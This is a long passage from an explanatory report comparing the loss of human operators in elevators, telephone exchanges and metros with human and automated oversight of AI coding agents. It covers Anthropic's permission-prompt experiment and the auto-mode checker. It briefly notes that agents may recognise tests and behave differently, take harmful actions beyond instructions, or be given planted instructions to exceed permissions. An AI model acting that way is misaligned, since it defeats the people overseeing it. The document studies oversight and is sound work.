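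The company first responded by putting drivers back in control when the line reopened three days later. The transport minister said driverless running would resume only after the company had found the cause and acted on it, according to The Japan Times (2019). It resumed at the end of August, after the company altered the trains so that one with a broken direction cable could not start using a direction stored in its memory.

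The Japan Transport Safety Board also looked at why the design had passed its reviews. It concluded that the railway, the vehicle manufacturer and the equipment manufacturer had probably not agreed clearly enough on who was designing what, and had probably not looked hard enough for dangers beforehand. Each company could reasonably assume that another company's part of the design would catch a train going backwards.

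### How callers got help after the operator left

The switchboard operator's emergency work disappeared less dramatically. After a city changed over to dial, lifting the handset no longer connected the caller to an operator. A caller in trouble had to find and dial the number of the police or fire station, or dial the operator and wait in the same queue as callers with ordinary enquiries.

Five women died in a house fire in London's Wimpole Street in November 1935. A neighbour who had telephoned for help was still waiting for an operator when the fire engines arrived, and complained in a letter to The Times. London introduced 999 in June 1937. Operators still answered the calls, but a red lamp and a buzzer alerted them to answer emergency calls first. This restored the priority that callers used to get when operators heard they were frightened.

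The United States took far longer. A presidential commission on crime recommended a single national number in 1967, and AT&T chose 911 in January 1968. The first call came from Haleyville, Alabama, that February, 46 years after the Bell System's first fully automatic exchange. Local governments had to build and pay for the answering centres, and about half the population still lacked the service in the mid-1980s.

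A short emergency number let callers reach help quickly again, but it did not show the person answering which line was calling, as the lamp on a switchboard had. A caller who could not speak, or did not know the address, was in a worse position than one with a switchboard operator in 1915. Enhanced 911, which spread from the 1970s, sent the caller's number and address to the person answering. The ability to locate callers was lost a second time with mobile phones, because a number no longer corresponded to a fixed address. This time the change was to the telephone rather than the exchange. In 1996 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, ordered mobile carriers to start supplying callers' locations.

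### One fault in 114 switches

By 1990 computers were routing AT&T's long-distance calls through 114 large switches. On the afternoon of 15 January, one of them in New York detected a minor fault and reset itself, as its designers intended. The reset took a few seconds. What followed kept about half of the calls on AT&T's long-distance network from getting through for nine hours:

1. The New York switch told the others to send it no calls while it reset.
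2. When it was ready, it began sending out calls again. Each switch that received one updated its records to show that New York was back.
3. If a second call arrived from New York within about a hundredth of a second, while the update was still under way, an error in the program damaged the receiving switch's data.
4. That switch detected the damage and reset itself, telling its neighbours to send it no calls. When it came back, it did to them what New York had done to it.

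AT&T had installed the faulty program on all 114 switches a month earlier. Each switch had a backup processor, but the backup ran the same program and failed in the same way. If one human operator had fainted, the others would not have been affected in the same way.

Each switch was also fail-safe on its own, because it stopped and restarted as soon as it found bad data. The engineers had not foreseen that the restart would spread the fault. A safe state for one machine can be harmful when others depend on it. Otis's elevators didn't have this problem, because a stopped car doesn't affect the car in the next shaft.

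Remote monitoring alerted managers at AT&T's network centre in New Jersey within minutes, as warnings spread across their screens. The managers had no reason to doubt the warnings, but they could not act effectively because nobody yet knew what was wrong. Engineers eventually steadied the network by reducing message traffic between the switches, and then went back to the earlier program.

In September 1991, power equipment failed at an AT&T building in Manhattan, and the telephone switches ran on batteries for about six hours while nobody responded to the alarms. Some of the staff who might have responded were at a class on a new alarm system. When the batteries ran down, air traffic controllers lost their lines and the city's three main airports had to stop flights.

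After these and other failures, the FCC required telephone companies from 1992 to report any outage that lasted at least 30 minutes and could affect 50,000 or more customers. It soon lowered the threshold to 30,000 customers. The rule partly corrects the bias in accident reports, because companies had to file whether or not the failure made the news.

Richard Kuhn, a computer scientist at NIST, analysed the first two years of reports and found that human error caused about half of the outages, including errors by outsiders such as construction crews who cut cables. Software faults caused about one in seven outages and only 2 percent of the customer time lost, so the famous 1990 failure was a poor guide to the usual causes.

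Even these reports left out small failures and faults that staff caught in time. In 2004 the FCC extended the reporting requirement to mobile networks but made the reports confidential, so outside researchers can no longer repeat Kuhn's count.

### Thirteen hours at Optus

An outage at the Australian telephone company Optus on 18 September 2025 affected far fewer calls. It began just after midnight with an upgrade to a firewall, a device that controls traffic between parts of a network. Over about 13 hours, 455 of customers' 605 calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, failed. Two deaths were linked to the outage.

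Most ordinary calls still connected, and emergency calls were such a small share of the traffic that losing three-quarters of them barely changed the totals. People who saw early warnings, including signs of failing calls after the upgrade, found harmless explanations for them. Customers who couldn't reach Triple Zero rang Optus's call centre, where staff did not pass on the reports as an emergency. The company did not recognise the problem until early afternoon.

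The partial failure also weakened the backup for emergency calls. In Australia, a mobile phone that can't reach its own network should place an emergency call through another carrier's. But Optus's towers were still transmitting, so many phones stayed connected to a network that couldn't complete the call. A complete breakdown might have been safer for these callers, because their phones would have switched to another network.

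Optus had already been investigated over a national outage in November 2023, which stopped more than 2,000 emergency calls and led the regulator to fine the company A$12 million. That failure was obvious because millions of customers lost service at once. The penalties and new rules that followed gave Optus strong reasons to take emergency calls seriously, but they could not make a less visible failure easier to notice.

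A local operator would have found the fault on the first call. If she had heard nothing on the police line, she would have tried another way to reach them while the caller waited. The automatic network separated connecting calls from finding another route when a connection failed. The equipment had no other way to send the call, and the engineers who could have provided one weren't listening to it.

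### What remote monitoring needs

A person monitoring remotely can replace an operator's attention only if the system signals the right fault, and that person believes the signal and has the time and means to act.

| Failure | Signal for the right fault | Someone who believed it | Time to act | Way to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokohama, 2019 | None before the crash | Nobody had a warning to believe | 8 seconds | Dispatchers could stop trains |
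| AT&T, January 1990 | Yes, within minutes | Yes | 9 hours | None until engineers understood the fault |
| AT&T, New York, 1991 | Yes | Nobody responded | About 6 hours | Staff could have restored the power supply |
| Optus, 2025 | Yes, but faint | No | About 13 hours | Engineers could have reversed the upgrade |

More screens or staff would have helped in only some of these cases. Even with a perfect alarm, a dispatcher at Yokohama would have had eight seconds to notice it, understand it and choose the right train. When harm comes that fast, the check has to be on the machine, which is where the company put it. The AT&T managers of 1990 already had an alarm, and a rehearsed procedure for returning to the old program would have helped them more.

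Belief is the hardest of the four to provide. Most alarms are false or trivial, so dismissing one is usually correct, and people who watch for rare faults also become less attentive over time. A signal that is hard to misread helps. A test call to the emergency number after every change either connects or doesn't, whereas a slight rise in failed calls can have many causes. The British rules for driverless trains go further and put the burden on the person who wants to carry on. A controller must record the suspected cause of a door fault before the train may leave. A similar rule at Optus would have required an engineer to show why calls were failing before treating the upgrade as finished.

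The same four questions apply to a company that monitors AI agents. An agent can delete files in less time than the Yokohama train took to reach the buffer, so a person reading its log can't stop it in time. It can also make small errors for weeks while its overall results look normal, and developers have discovered some of their agents' actions on outside websites only long afterwards. Many agents run on the same model, just as AT&T's switches ran the same program, so a second copy is a poor check on the first.

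Deployers can find out before an accident which of the four they lack. They can plant a harmless fault, such as an instruction designed to make the agent exceed its permissions in a test account, and time how long someone takes to notice it, take it seriously and stop the agent. Unlike an accident report, this test also produces a record when the monitoring works.

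## Inspection records and accident statistics

Accident investigators see only the machines that failed, but elevator inspectors also visit ones that work, so inspection records partly correct for this bias. Elevator operators rode in the car all day and had to report any defect promptly. Inspectors took over the duty of reporting defects, but they may see a car only once or twice a year.

### What inspectors check

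Nobody may ride a new elevator in California until the state has inspected it. The company that installed it must first confirm that the elevator's safety equipment works, and a state engineer then watches the tests, according to *Elevator Unit*, the California Department of Industrial Relations' page of answers for owners. The state inspects again after any alteration or long shutdown, and otherwise usually once a year.

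The New York State Comptroller distinguishes an inspection, in which someone looks at the elevator's parts, from a test, in which someone runs them. New York City requires both, and CooperatorNews' *Elevator Safety & Inspections* describes the schedule it adopted in 2009:

- Every year an inspector examines the elevator by eye.
- Every year a maintenance company also tests the safety equipment.
- Every five years the company loads the car with weights up to its rated capacity and runs it at full speed.

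The national code allows other methods for the five-year test, but California's regulators have proposed to rule them out. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons*, the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board argues that these methods don't put the whole elevator under the forces of a real load at a real speed, so a brake might pass on its own while a part connected to it is about to fail. The board also acknowledges that, apart from certain hydraulic models, California had never required periodic tests of elevators installed before October 1998, the oldest in the state.

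The response to a failed inspection depends on the danger. If a California inspector finds an imminent hazard, the elevator stops running at once. For lesser defects, the owner gets a written order and must send proof of repair by a deadline, after which the state can shut the elevator down. When an elevator injures someone in Los Angeles, the owner must take it out of service, which protects other passengers. To preserve the evidence, nobody may adjust or repair it until a city inspector has investigated.

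### From insurers to private inspection firms

For many years, insurance companies' inspectors carried out most elevator inspections in California. From 1951, the state accepted insurers' reports only from inspectors who had passed its examination. Dee Swerrie, a former head of the state's elevator unit, recalls in The Code Reporter's *Employee Safety* that the first state inspectors carried guns to help enforce the rules, though he found no record of any of them using one.

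California's certified elevator inspectors must still work for an insurer or a city, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Qualifications for Certified Inspectors*. They need four years of technical experience, including at least one with elevators, and 90 days of supervised training. The state can revoke an inspector's certificate for failing to file true reports. Massachusetts similarly licenses elevator operators.

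New York turned to private firms. By 1999 three companies were inspecting elevators on the city's behalf, and together with city staff they completed 37,963 inspections in six months, compared with 16,944 in the whole of fiscal year 1997, as Habitat's *Going Up* reports. Singh and Vyas, in *Elevators*, a presentation for the city's buildings department, show who did the work in 2013:

| Inspectors | Number of inspectors | Inspections and tests | Average per inspector |
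|---|---|---|---|
| City employees | 34 | 23,105 | 680 |
| Three firms under contract to the city | 44 | 60,172 | 1,368 |
| 168 firms working for owners | 829 | 97,560 | 118 |

Each contract inspector did five or six inspections every working day, about twice as many as an inspector on the city's own staff. The jobs weren't identical, so the difference doesn't prove that anyone was rushing.

Since January 2022, owners have also had to hire an approved agency for the yearly visual inspection, according to the NYC Department of Buildings' *Periodic Elevator Inspections Must be Performed by Approved Agency* (2021). The agency can't be affiliated with the firm that maintains the elevator, which keeps mechanics from inspecting their own work. But the owner is still the inspector's customer and would rather not hear about expensive faults. An insurer's inspector had a better incentive, because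 the insurer would have to pay if the elevator hurt someone.

### The Los Angeles audit

Los Angeles has inspected its own elevators since 1898, while every other city in California relies on the state. The City Controller's *Elevating Safety* (2018) examines the programme, in which 24 inspectors were responsible for about 23,700 elevators, escalators and similar machines.

In October 2017, 19 percent of the machines (4,637) were overdue for their yearly inspection. Inspectors checked each one about every 14 months, compared with every 18 months for the state. The city had cut an earlier backlog from about 4,400 to 445 by 2009, but then let it grow again. Over three years, inspectors worked more than 20,000 hours of overtime on yearly inspections without catching up.

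The weaknesses in follow-up look worse than the delays. Between 2012 and 2016 the department issued 10,994 orders to comply, most often to fix something. It could not easily tell why it had issued them or how many were still open, because the details were in paper files. One elevator had the same minor violation five years in a row, and the department never issued an order for it. Inspectors recorded only faults, so a blank form could mean either that the pit under the elevator was in good order or that nobody had checked it.

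The department also chose not to shut down elevators whose owners had not paid the inspection fee, although this was legal and one of its strongest penalties. Managers thought a shutdown would inconvenience riders, which was a reasonable concern because the riders did not owe the money. But the state does shut down elevators over unpaid fees, and it almost never has to write one off.

Even so, the department blamed few accidents on equipment. In 2015 and 2016 it investigated 311 accidents with injuries, 221 of them on escalators, mostly when people lost their balance. It attributed 16 of the 311 to equipment, such as a car stopping above or below the landing. That is about one equipment accident a year for every 3,000 machines.

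The department was judging machines it had inspected itself, which gave it a reason to blame the passenger. The auditors read all 311 reports but did not reinvestigate the accidents. They also did not compare machines overdue for inspection with those inspected on time, so the audit can't show whether the backlog hurt anyone.

### New York changes its rules

Before 2009, New York City required elevator inspections and tests at least five times every two years. Kenny Breglio, who ran an elevator company, told Habitat that the city changed the system because owners received violations and didn't make the repairs. Under the new rules, the company that tests an elevator must do so in front of a witness from an unaffiliated firm. One contractor told CooperatorNews that the witness cost owners between $500 and $2,000.

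Inspectors reported violations in 61 percent of inspections in the first months, up from 41 percent the year before, according to CooperatorNews. The Real Deal's *DOB nabs more violators due to new elevator standards* (2009) reports that about 15,720 elevators needed repairs. The elevators can't have deteriorated that much in a year. Inspectors were presumably looking harder or applying stricter rules, so the number of violations depends partly on how inspectors do their work. The city was also doing fewer inspections, with the monthly average falling from 7,930 before the change to 5,723 after it, according to a borough president's report cited in Habitat.

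Missed inspections remained a problem. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report On The Department Of Buildings Elevator Inspections And Follow-Up Activities* (2010) found that nearly a fifth of the elevators in its sample had no periodic inspection in 2009. The city often failed to follow up properly when an inspector could not get into a building. A later audit by the New York State Comptroller found no evidence that the city's contractors had done 8,087 of the 62,166 inspections required in 2015.

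The state's auditors, with city inspectors, also watched nine private inspectors examine 12 elevators. Three of the nine missed defective door restrictors, a fault that can let a door open between floors. Another noticed wear on the hoist cables but had no gauge to measure it. Two had already signed certificates for 15 elevators they had not yet visited, so a signed certificate was not proof of a visit. The auditors chose the 12 elevators by judgement, so the results cannot be generalized to the whole city.

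A simple calculation suggests that careless inspections matter more than late ones. Suppose a dangerous fault appears at a random time and nobody but the inspector will notice it. If inspectors come every T months and have a probability p of catching the fault on each visit, it lasts on average

T/2 + T(1 − p)/p months.

With perfect yearly inspections, a fault goes unfound for an average of six months. On Los Angeles's 14-month cycle, the average is seven months. If yearly inspectors catch only half of such faults, it rises to 18 months, and that figure holds only if each visit is equally likely to catch a fault that earlier visits missed. An inspector who overlooks something once may overlook it every year, and one Los Angeles inspector had covered the same district for 17 years. This is a good reason to rotate inspectors, as the Los Angeles auditors advised.

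### Does inspection reduce injuries?

Simply comparing inspected machines or workplaces with uninspected ones may not show whether inspections reduce accidents, because regulators often visit places that have just had an accident. Those places are more dangerous than average, and their injury rates tend to fall after a bad year whether or not an inspector comes.

California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, unintentionally provided a way around this between 1996 and 2006 by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared changes in injuries over time at 409 of these workplaces and 409 that were eligible but not chosen, matched by industry, region and number of employees. It used workers' compensation claims instead of employers'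 own injury logs, because injuries can appear to rise when an inspector tells a company to keep better logs.

Inspected workplaces had 9.4 percent fewer injuries than the comparison group (95 percent confidence interval, about 2 to 18 percent). The cost of injuries fell by 26 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 8 to 51 percent). The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales. In testimony to Congress that June, Levine (2012) said the benefit seemed to last at least five years.

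He also called the study a randomised controlled trial, which slightly overstates its design. The researchers didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its names, so they built the comparison group themselves. For that reason, the U.S. Department of Labor rated the evidence as moderate in a review, though it considered the study well conducted.

A later study used truly random selection. When a federal office had more dangerous workplaces on its list than it could visit, software picked which ones to inspect, and inspectors arrived unannounced. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated that each inspection led to 9 percent fewer serious injuries over five years.

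The analysis that the researchers had specified beforehand gave a weaker result, a 4 percent reduction at inspected workplaces, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about 7 percent of the time. The 4 percent is probably too low, because inspectors later visited about a quarter of the comparison group as well. Even so, it deserves more trust than an estimate from an analysis chosen afterwards.

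The U.S. Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016) found no statistically significant effect. It combined a randomised trial at 2,520 worksites with a comparison of worksites just above and just below the injury rate that triggered an inspection. A trial of that size could easily miss an effect of a few percent. Together, the studies suggest that inspections probably have some benefit, though a large one is doubtful.

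Applying this to elevators takes some caution. Cal/OSHA also runs California's elevator unit, but these studies covered general workplace inspections, in which an inspector can change how managers train people as well as how they guard machines. The studies also measured the effect of an extra visit on workplaces already subject to regulation, so they can't show what would happen if inspections ended and owners knew it.

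Elevators may also have less room for improvement. If the Los Angeles department judged the causes correctly, perfect equipment would have prevented only 16 of the 311 accidents, or 5 percent. But that number may be low because inspection and maintenance were working.

In the federal study, Johnson and colleagues calculated that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where a visit would help most. California already does something similar by giving two-year permits to elevators that are in safe condition and have full maintenance contracts. The Los Angeles auditors suggested that the city do the same, which would free inspectors to visit elevators that are less well maintained.

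### How often elevators hurt people

Singh and Vyas report between 89 and 108 elevator incidents a year in New York from 2010 to 2014, including those involving elevator workers. They also estimate 30 million trips a day, which works out to roughly one reported incident per 100 million trips. The data start after the 2009 change and show no clear trend, so they can't show whether the new rules helped.

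Elevators and escalators kill about 27 people a year nationally, according to a federal estimate that the Los Angeles City Controller cites. CooperatorNews reports about 30 deaths and 17,000 injuries a year, and says people who maintain or clean elevators account for almost half of the deaths.

Between 1907 and 1918, when operators ran most passenger elevators, about 60 people a year died on elevators in Manhattan. The whole country now has far more elevators and fewer than half as many deaths a year. Interlocks, better brakes, safety codes and inspection all arrived over the same century, and no one can tell from these totals how much each one helped. The totals do show that elevators could lose their operators and still become much safer.

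### Why driverless metros are hard to compare

Comparing the accident records of Yokohama's driverless line and Chicago's motormen is almost worthless as a test of whether driverless trains are safer. The Yokohama line ran for 25 years before the 2019 crash, while Chicago's motormen had 35 collisions with injuries in about a decade. But Chicago's network was much larger and older, and for years much of it lacked automatic protection to keep trains apart. Such protection works just as well with a driver in the cab, so its benefits shouldn't be attributed to removing the driver.

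Platform doors also make it hard to compare the safety of driverless and driven metros. Many of the people who die on metros have fallen or jumped onto the track, and platform doors keep most people off it whether or not the train has a driver. Lille's driverless line opened with such doors in 1983, while most older lines had none. Vancouver's driverless trains have run without them since the 1980s, and people have died on the tracks there.

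Paris installed platform doors on Line 1, which dates from 1900, before converting it to driverless trains in 2011 and 2012. A comparison of the years before and after would therefore mix the effects of the two changes. It would be fairer to compare driverless lines with driven lines of similar age that also have platform doors, such as the newer part of London's Jubilee line.

Even a fair comparison would need a lot of data. One serious accident in 25 years is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one every four or five years to one every thousand years. Railways can learn faster from smaller failures, such as Washington's station overruns. Most of the early overruns happened in automatic mode, but comparing the rates would require knowing how many stops trains made in each mode. Even then, the comparison would not show how trains perform without an operator, because one was on board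 in both modes.

### When a yearly visit is informative

An inspector who comes once a year can judge the rest of the year only if the machine behaves the same whether or not someone is watching, changes slowly between visits, and fails in ways that a known test reveals.

An elevator works the same way whether or not it is being inspected, because a door switch can't detect an inspection, but an AI agent might recognise a test and act differently. The people around the elevator are less reliable. Before the 1988 Los Angeles fire, someone had left three cars switched out of the recall system. Unannounced visits help because they show a building in its ordinary state, but owners in New York arrange their own tests and know when the inspector is coming.

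A steel rope usually wears slowly, over months or years, but a door restrictor can break suddenly, even the day after an inspection. An average New York elevator makes 500 trips a day, or more than 180,000 between yearly inspections. An interlock protects against sudden faults better than an inspector does because it checks the door on every trip. The inspector's most useful job is to make sure the interlock still works.

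Inspections test only for weaknesses that somebody already knows about, and this limit is the hardest to overcome. It applies even to running a full car at full speed, which reveals weaknesses that a visual check would miss. The elevators at One New York Plaza could have passed every required test in July 1970, but no inspector was checking whether a car would stop at a burning floor, as one did a month later.

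## Experiments on people who supervise automatic machines

A company can cover the long gaps between yearly inspections by keeping a person beside the machine all the time, as BART and the Washington metro did when they left operators in the cabs of automatic trains. This works only if someone who no longer drives still notices trouble and steps in. Psychologists began testing that during the Second World War, and in 2026 Anthropic ran a large experiment on people who approve a coding agent's actions.

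### The clock test

During the Second World War, British aircrews on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to the National Academies chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*.

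In a study published in 1948, Mackworth tested people on a simple imitation of the job. For two hours they watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial in single steps, and they had to report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Later researchers found the same pattern in many other tasks, and at least half of the total loss usually came in the first 15 minutes.

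Lack of effort doesn't seem to have caused the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but that urging people to pay attention, which Mackworth tried, had no effect. Telling staff to be more careful after a missed alarm is therefore unlikely to help.

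Researchers still disagree about what declines. People may get worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may see it as well as before but want more evidence before reporting it. Signal detection theory has a separate measure for each. Sensitivity (d′) is the difference between the average impressions that the signal and the background make, divided by the spread of those impressions. The criterion is how strong an impression has to be before someone reports a signal. Two 1963 studies reached opposite conclusions about which one changes. People may also stop looking for a while, which is hard to distinguish from a change in either measure.

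Raising the criterion can be reasonable when trouble is rare. Suppose one permission prompt in 200 is dangerous, and a reviewer suspects 80 percent of dangerous prompts and 5 percent of harmless ones. The reviewer will suspect about 11 of every 200 prompts, and only 7 percent of those suspicions will be right. If one prompt in four were dangerous, 84 percent would be right. People who have learned that their doubts are usually mistaken will explain away real problems too, as staff at Optus did with the early signs of failing emergency calls.

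A 1969 experiment described in the review fits this account. Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of signals from 2 to 36 percent. As signals became more common, people reported more of them and raised more false alarms.

### The tasks that automation leaves to people

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, applied this research to industrial plants and aircraft. She argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate what they know how to and leave the rest to the operator. Usually the operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People do both tasks poorly, and automation makes them worse at both.

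The half-hour limit means nobody can watch effectively for a rare fault, so the plant needs an automatic alarm. Somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working, but operators will not keep checking equipment that has worked well for a long time. Requiring a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Britain requires railway controllers to record a reason before restarting a train, which takes more thought than logging numbers, but a controller could still enter a stock phrase without thinking about it.

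Taking over is harder still, because skills fade without practice and a good decision depends on knowing what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor called by an alarm has no such preparation, and needs more skill than usual because the plant is probably behaving strangely. Bainbridge thought only an automatic response would work for failures that develop within seconds, and that engineers shouldn't build the plant if they couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

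Companies install a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, then ask the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". The operator can judge whether the results look acceptable, but even with practice can't follow each decision as it happens.

The paper reports no new experiment, and its examples come from machines much simpler than an AI agent. Some of its remedies are practical, such as regular practice on a simulator or a period of manual control in every shift. Operators at one plant had apparently adopted the second remedy themselves, switching the process to manual at night when no managers were present. Bainbridge also noted that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

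### Train drivers and controllers in simulators

In most laboratory studies of vigilance, one signal a minute counts as a low rate, but a train driver may wait far longer for a fault. *Effects of Supervisory Train Control Technology on Operator Attention* (Marinakos, Sheridan and Multer, 2005) reports an experiment closer to real driving. Six people operated a simulated high-speed train on 45-minute round trips, each using all three modes of manual control, a form of cruise control and full automation. On average, two pieces of equipment failed per trip, and the only sign of each failure was a gauge that behaved oddly for 12 or 20 seconds. Occasionally, a car broke down on a level crossing ahead.

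With full automation, participants watched most of the gauges better than they did when driving, presumably because they had attention to spare, but they paid less attention to their speed. When a car blocked the track, they switched off the automatic control, then had to check their speed before they could decide how hard to brake. The cars became visible at roughly 500 metres, and a train at the crossing's speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 18 seconds. Participants rated full automation lowest for workload and highest for stress.

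Six people are too few to settle much, but a larger experiment had a similar result when people had to step in. Brandenburger and Jipp (2017), in *Effects of expertise for automatic train operations*, tested 26 train drivers in a realistic simulator and found that they reacted more slowly to critical events when automatic speed control was on. Experience made no significant difference, though a modest difference could easily go undetected in a group of that size.

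Drivers who supervise an automatic train may therefore notice faults on board better than those who drive manually, but they are slower to step in. This matters for grade 2 trains, where the driver is there mainly to watch the track and brake for whatever the machinery can't detect.

Automation also moves some of the work to other staff. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), a study for Europe's rail research programme, describes a Dutch simulation in which drivers and controllers worked together on a grade 2 line. The workload of the traffic and network controllers rose because information from the automatic trains didn't fit their existing systems and procedures. The report also predicts boredom, fatigue and loss of skill among Swedish drivers, but this is weaker evidence than the simulation because it comes from an analysis of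 the drivers' tasks.

### One dangerous command

Users of a coding agent supervise it in much smaller steps than a train driver supervises an automatic train. They may have to approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day. Anthropic tested how well people do this and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* on 7 August 2026.

Anthropic used a research vendor to hire 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also ran its automatic checker, the second AI model that reviews actions in auto mode, on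 the same commands.

Anthropic published both totals and the number of cases in which only one side blocked the command. The other numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Person blocked it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Checker allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the checker caught 89 percent. If a person had also reviewed everything the checker let through, with the same care, the total caught would have risen only from 937 to 943.

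The share of dangerous commands that people blocked also fell, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The checker's block rate did not change with the length of the session.

That decline resembles Mackworth's, but Anthropic's testers started from a much lower detection rate. *The vigilance decrement* compares three early laboratory studies in which people began by catching between about two-thirds and 85 percent of the signals. Anthropic's testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even when they were fresh, so fatigue within the session can explain only part of the result.

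The form of the prompt may be another cause. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes part of the trouble in 105 of 290 reports to user review. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets every command in the script run. However, Anthropic described its test commands as clearly dangerous, so probably many of the testers had stopped reading the prompts before they clicked.

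### What the experiment leaves open

An independent group should repeat the experiment, because Anthropic makes both the agent and the checker and gains when customers let agents run for longer. The company reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). A small bias in the analysis could not explain the gap between 143 and 937, but the design of the test could still have favoured the checker.

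The testers had nothing of their own to lose. A programmer whose company's database is at risk would probably read more carefully than someone paid to work in a test environment, who might correctly assume that nothing there could do real damage.

Anthropic examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment, but users had chosen their own modes, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, those extra sessions would lower its percentage.

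The experiment also covered only one kind of error, an obviously bad command. It didn't test whether people notice a plausible action that goes beyond their instructions, or a series of steps that are harmless individually but harmful together. The checker's 17 percent miss rate in Anthropic's earlier test came from 52 real cases of that harder kind. Anthropic collected them partly from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so people do catch some of them. The company conceded in the same article that for someone who reviews every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

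A catch rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, since a checker that blocked everything would score 100 percent. In Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 real actions by its own employees, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones, which is low enough for it to be useful. There is no comparable figure for the 1,053 testers.

### What users did with their prompts

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The experiment is much better evidence of inattention than this rate, which alone is little evidence of how carefully users read. Most prompts concern harmless actions, and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

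Users reject 39 percent of the plans an agent presents for approval before starting work, compared with 3 percent of individual actions. People clearly read the plans, but a rejection may often mean only that the user prefers another approach, so the two rates can't be used to compare how well people spot danger in plans and in actions.

Many users had already turned off some of the checks. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule approving some commands in advance. Most of these rules covered programs that can run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions began with every permission check off. A century earlier, people in Manhattan had disabled elevator door protection in much the same way, by leaving the emergency release on.

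*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) examined how software practitioners make permission decisions. The practitioners adjusted their supervision to the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the tool and the time they had. The paper warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A tool that learned from such approvals could therefore infer preferences that its users don't have.

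Experienced users also supervise differently from new ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used the agent for 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops or the user interrupts it.

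Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. This is plausible, but part of the increase may occur simply because people who have turned off the approval prompts can no longer refuse an action and can only interrupt. The experienced group also excludes everyone who tried the agent and gave up.

Users' reasons for interrupting suggest that they were mostly managing the work. In about a third of cases they supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent, and in another 17 percent they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Corrections can prevent harm, but these figures don't show how often they did. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users left more than 90 percent of turns uninterrupted.

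### The change of default on 14 August

When Anthropic first released auto mode, users had to turn it on. By default, they had to approve every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. Customers on Enterprise plans or using Anthropic's programming interface still had to opt in at first. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

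This change removed an operator. Under the old default, a person had to approve each action before the agent could proceed, as an elevator operator had to start the car. Now another model does most of the approving, and the person is more like a passenger with an alarm button. Elevator owners mainly wanted to save wages, while Anthropic's customers want agents that can work for hours without waiting for an answer.

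Unlike the elevator's door circuit, the checker has to judge every action it reviews, and it can be wrong. Sandboxes and access limits still apply where someone has set them up. Anthropic has also instructed the checker never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside address, even if the user asks for them. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This is stricter than ordinary review, but it still depends on a model recognising that an action is forbidden.

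When its actions are repeatedly blocked, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This at least alerts the user that something unusual has happened, which an ordinary stream of prompts does not. But it also creates the takeover problem that Bainbridge described, because the user may not have looked at the session for hours and has to work out what the agent has been trying to do. The user then resumes the kind of review in which 86 percent of testers approved a dangerous command.

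A better handover would briefly tell the user what the checker had blocked and ask for one decision about how to continue. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review the agent's high-stakes changes to live systems, but its experiment suggests that they will need something better than a series of approval buttons to do this well.

### Asking less often about larger decisions

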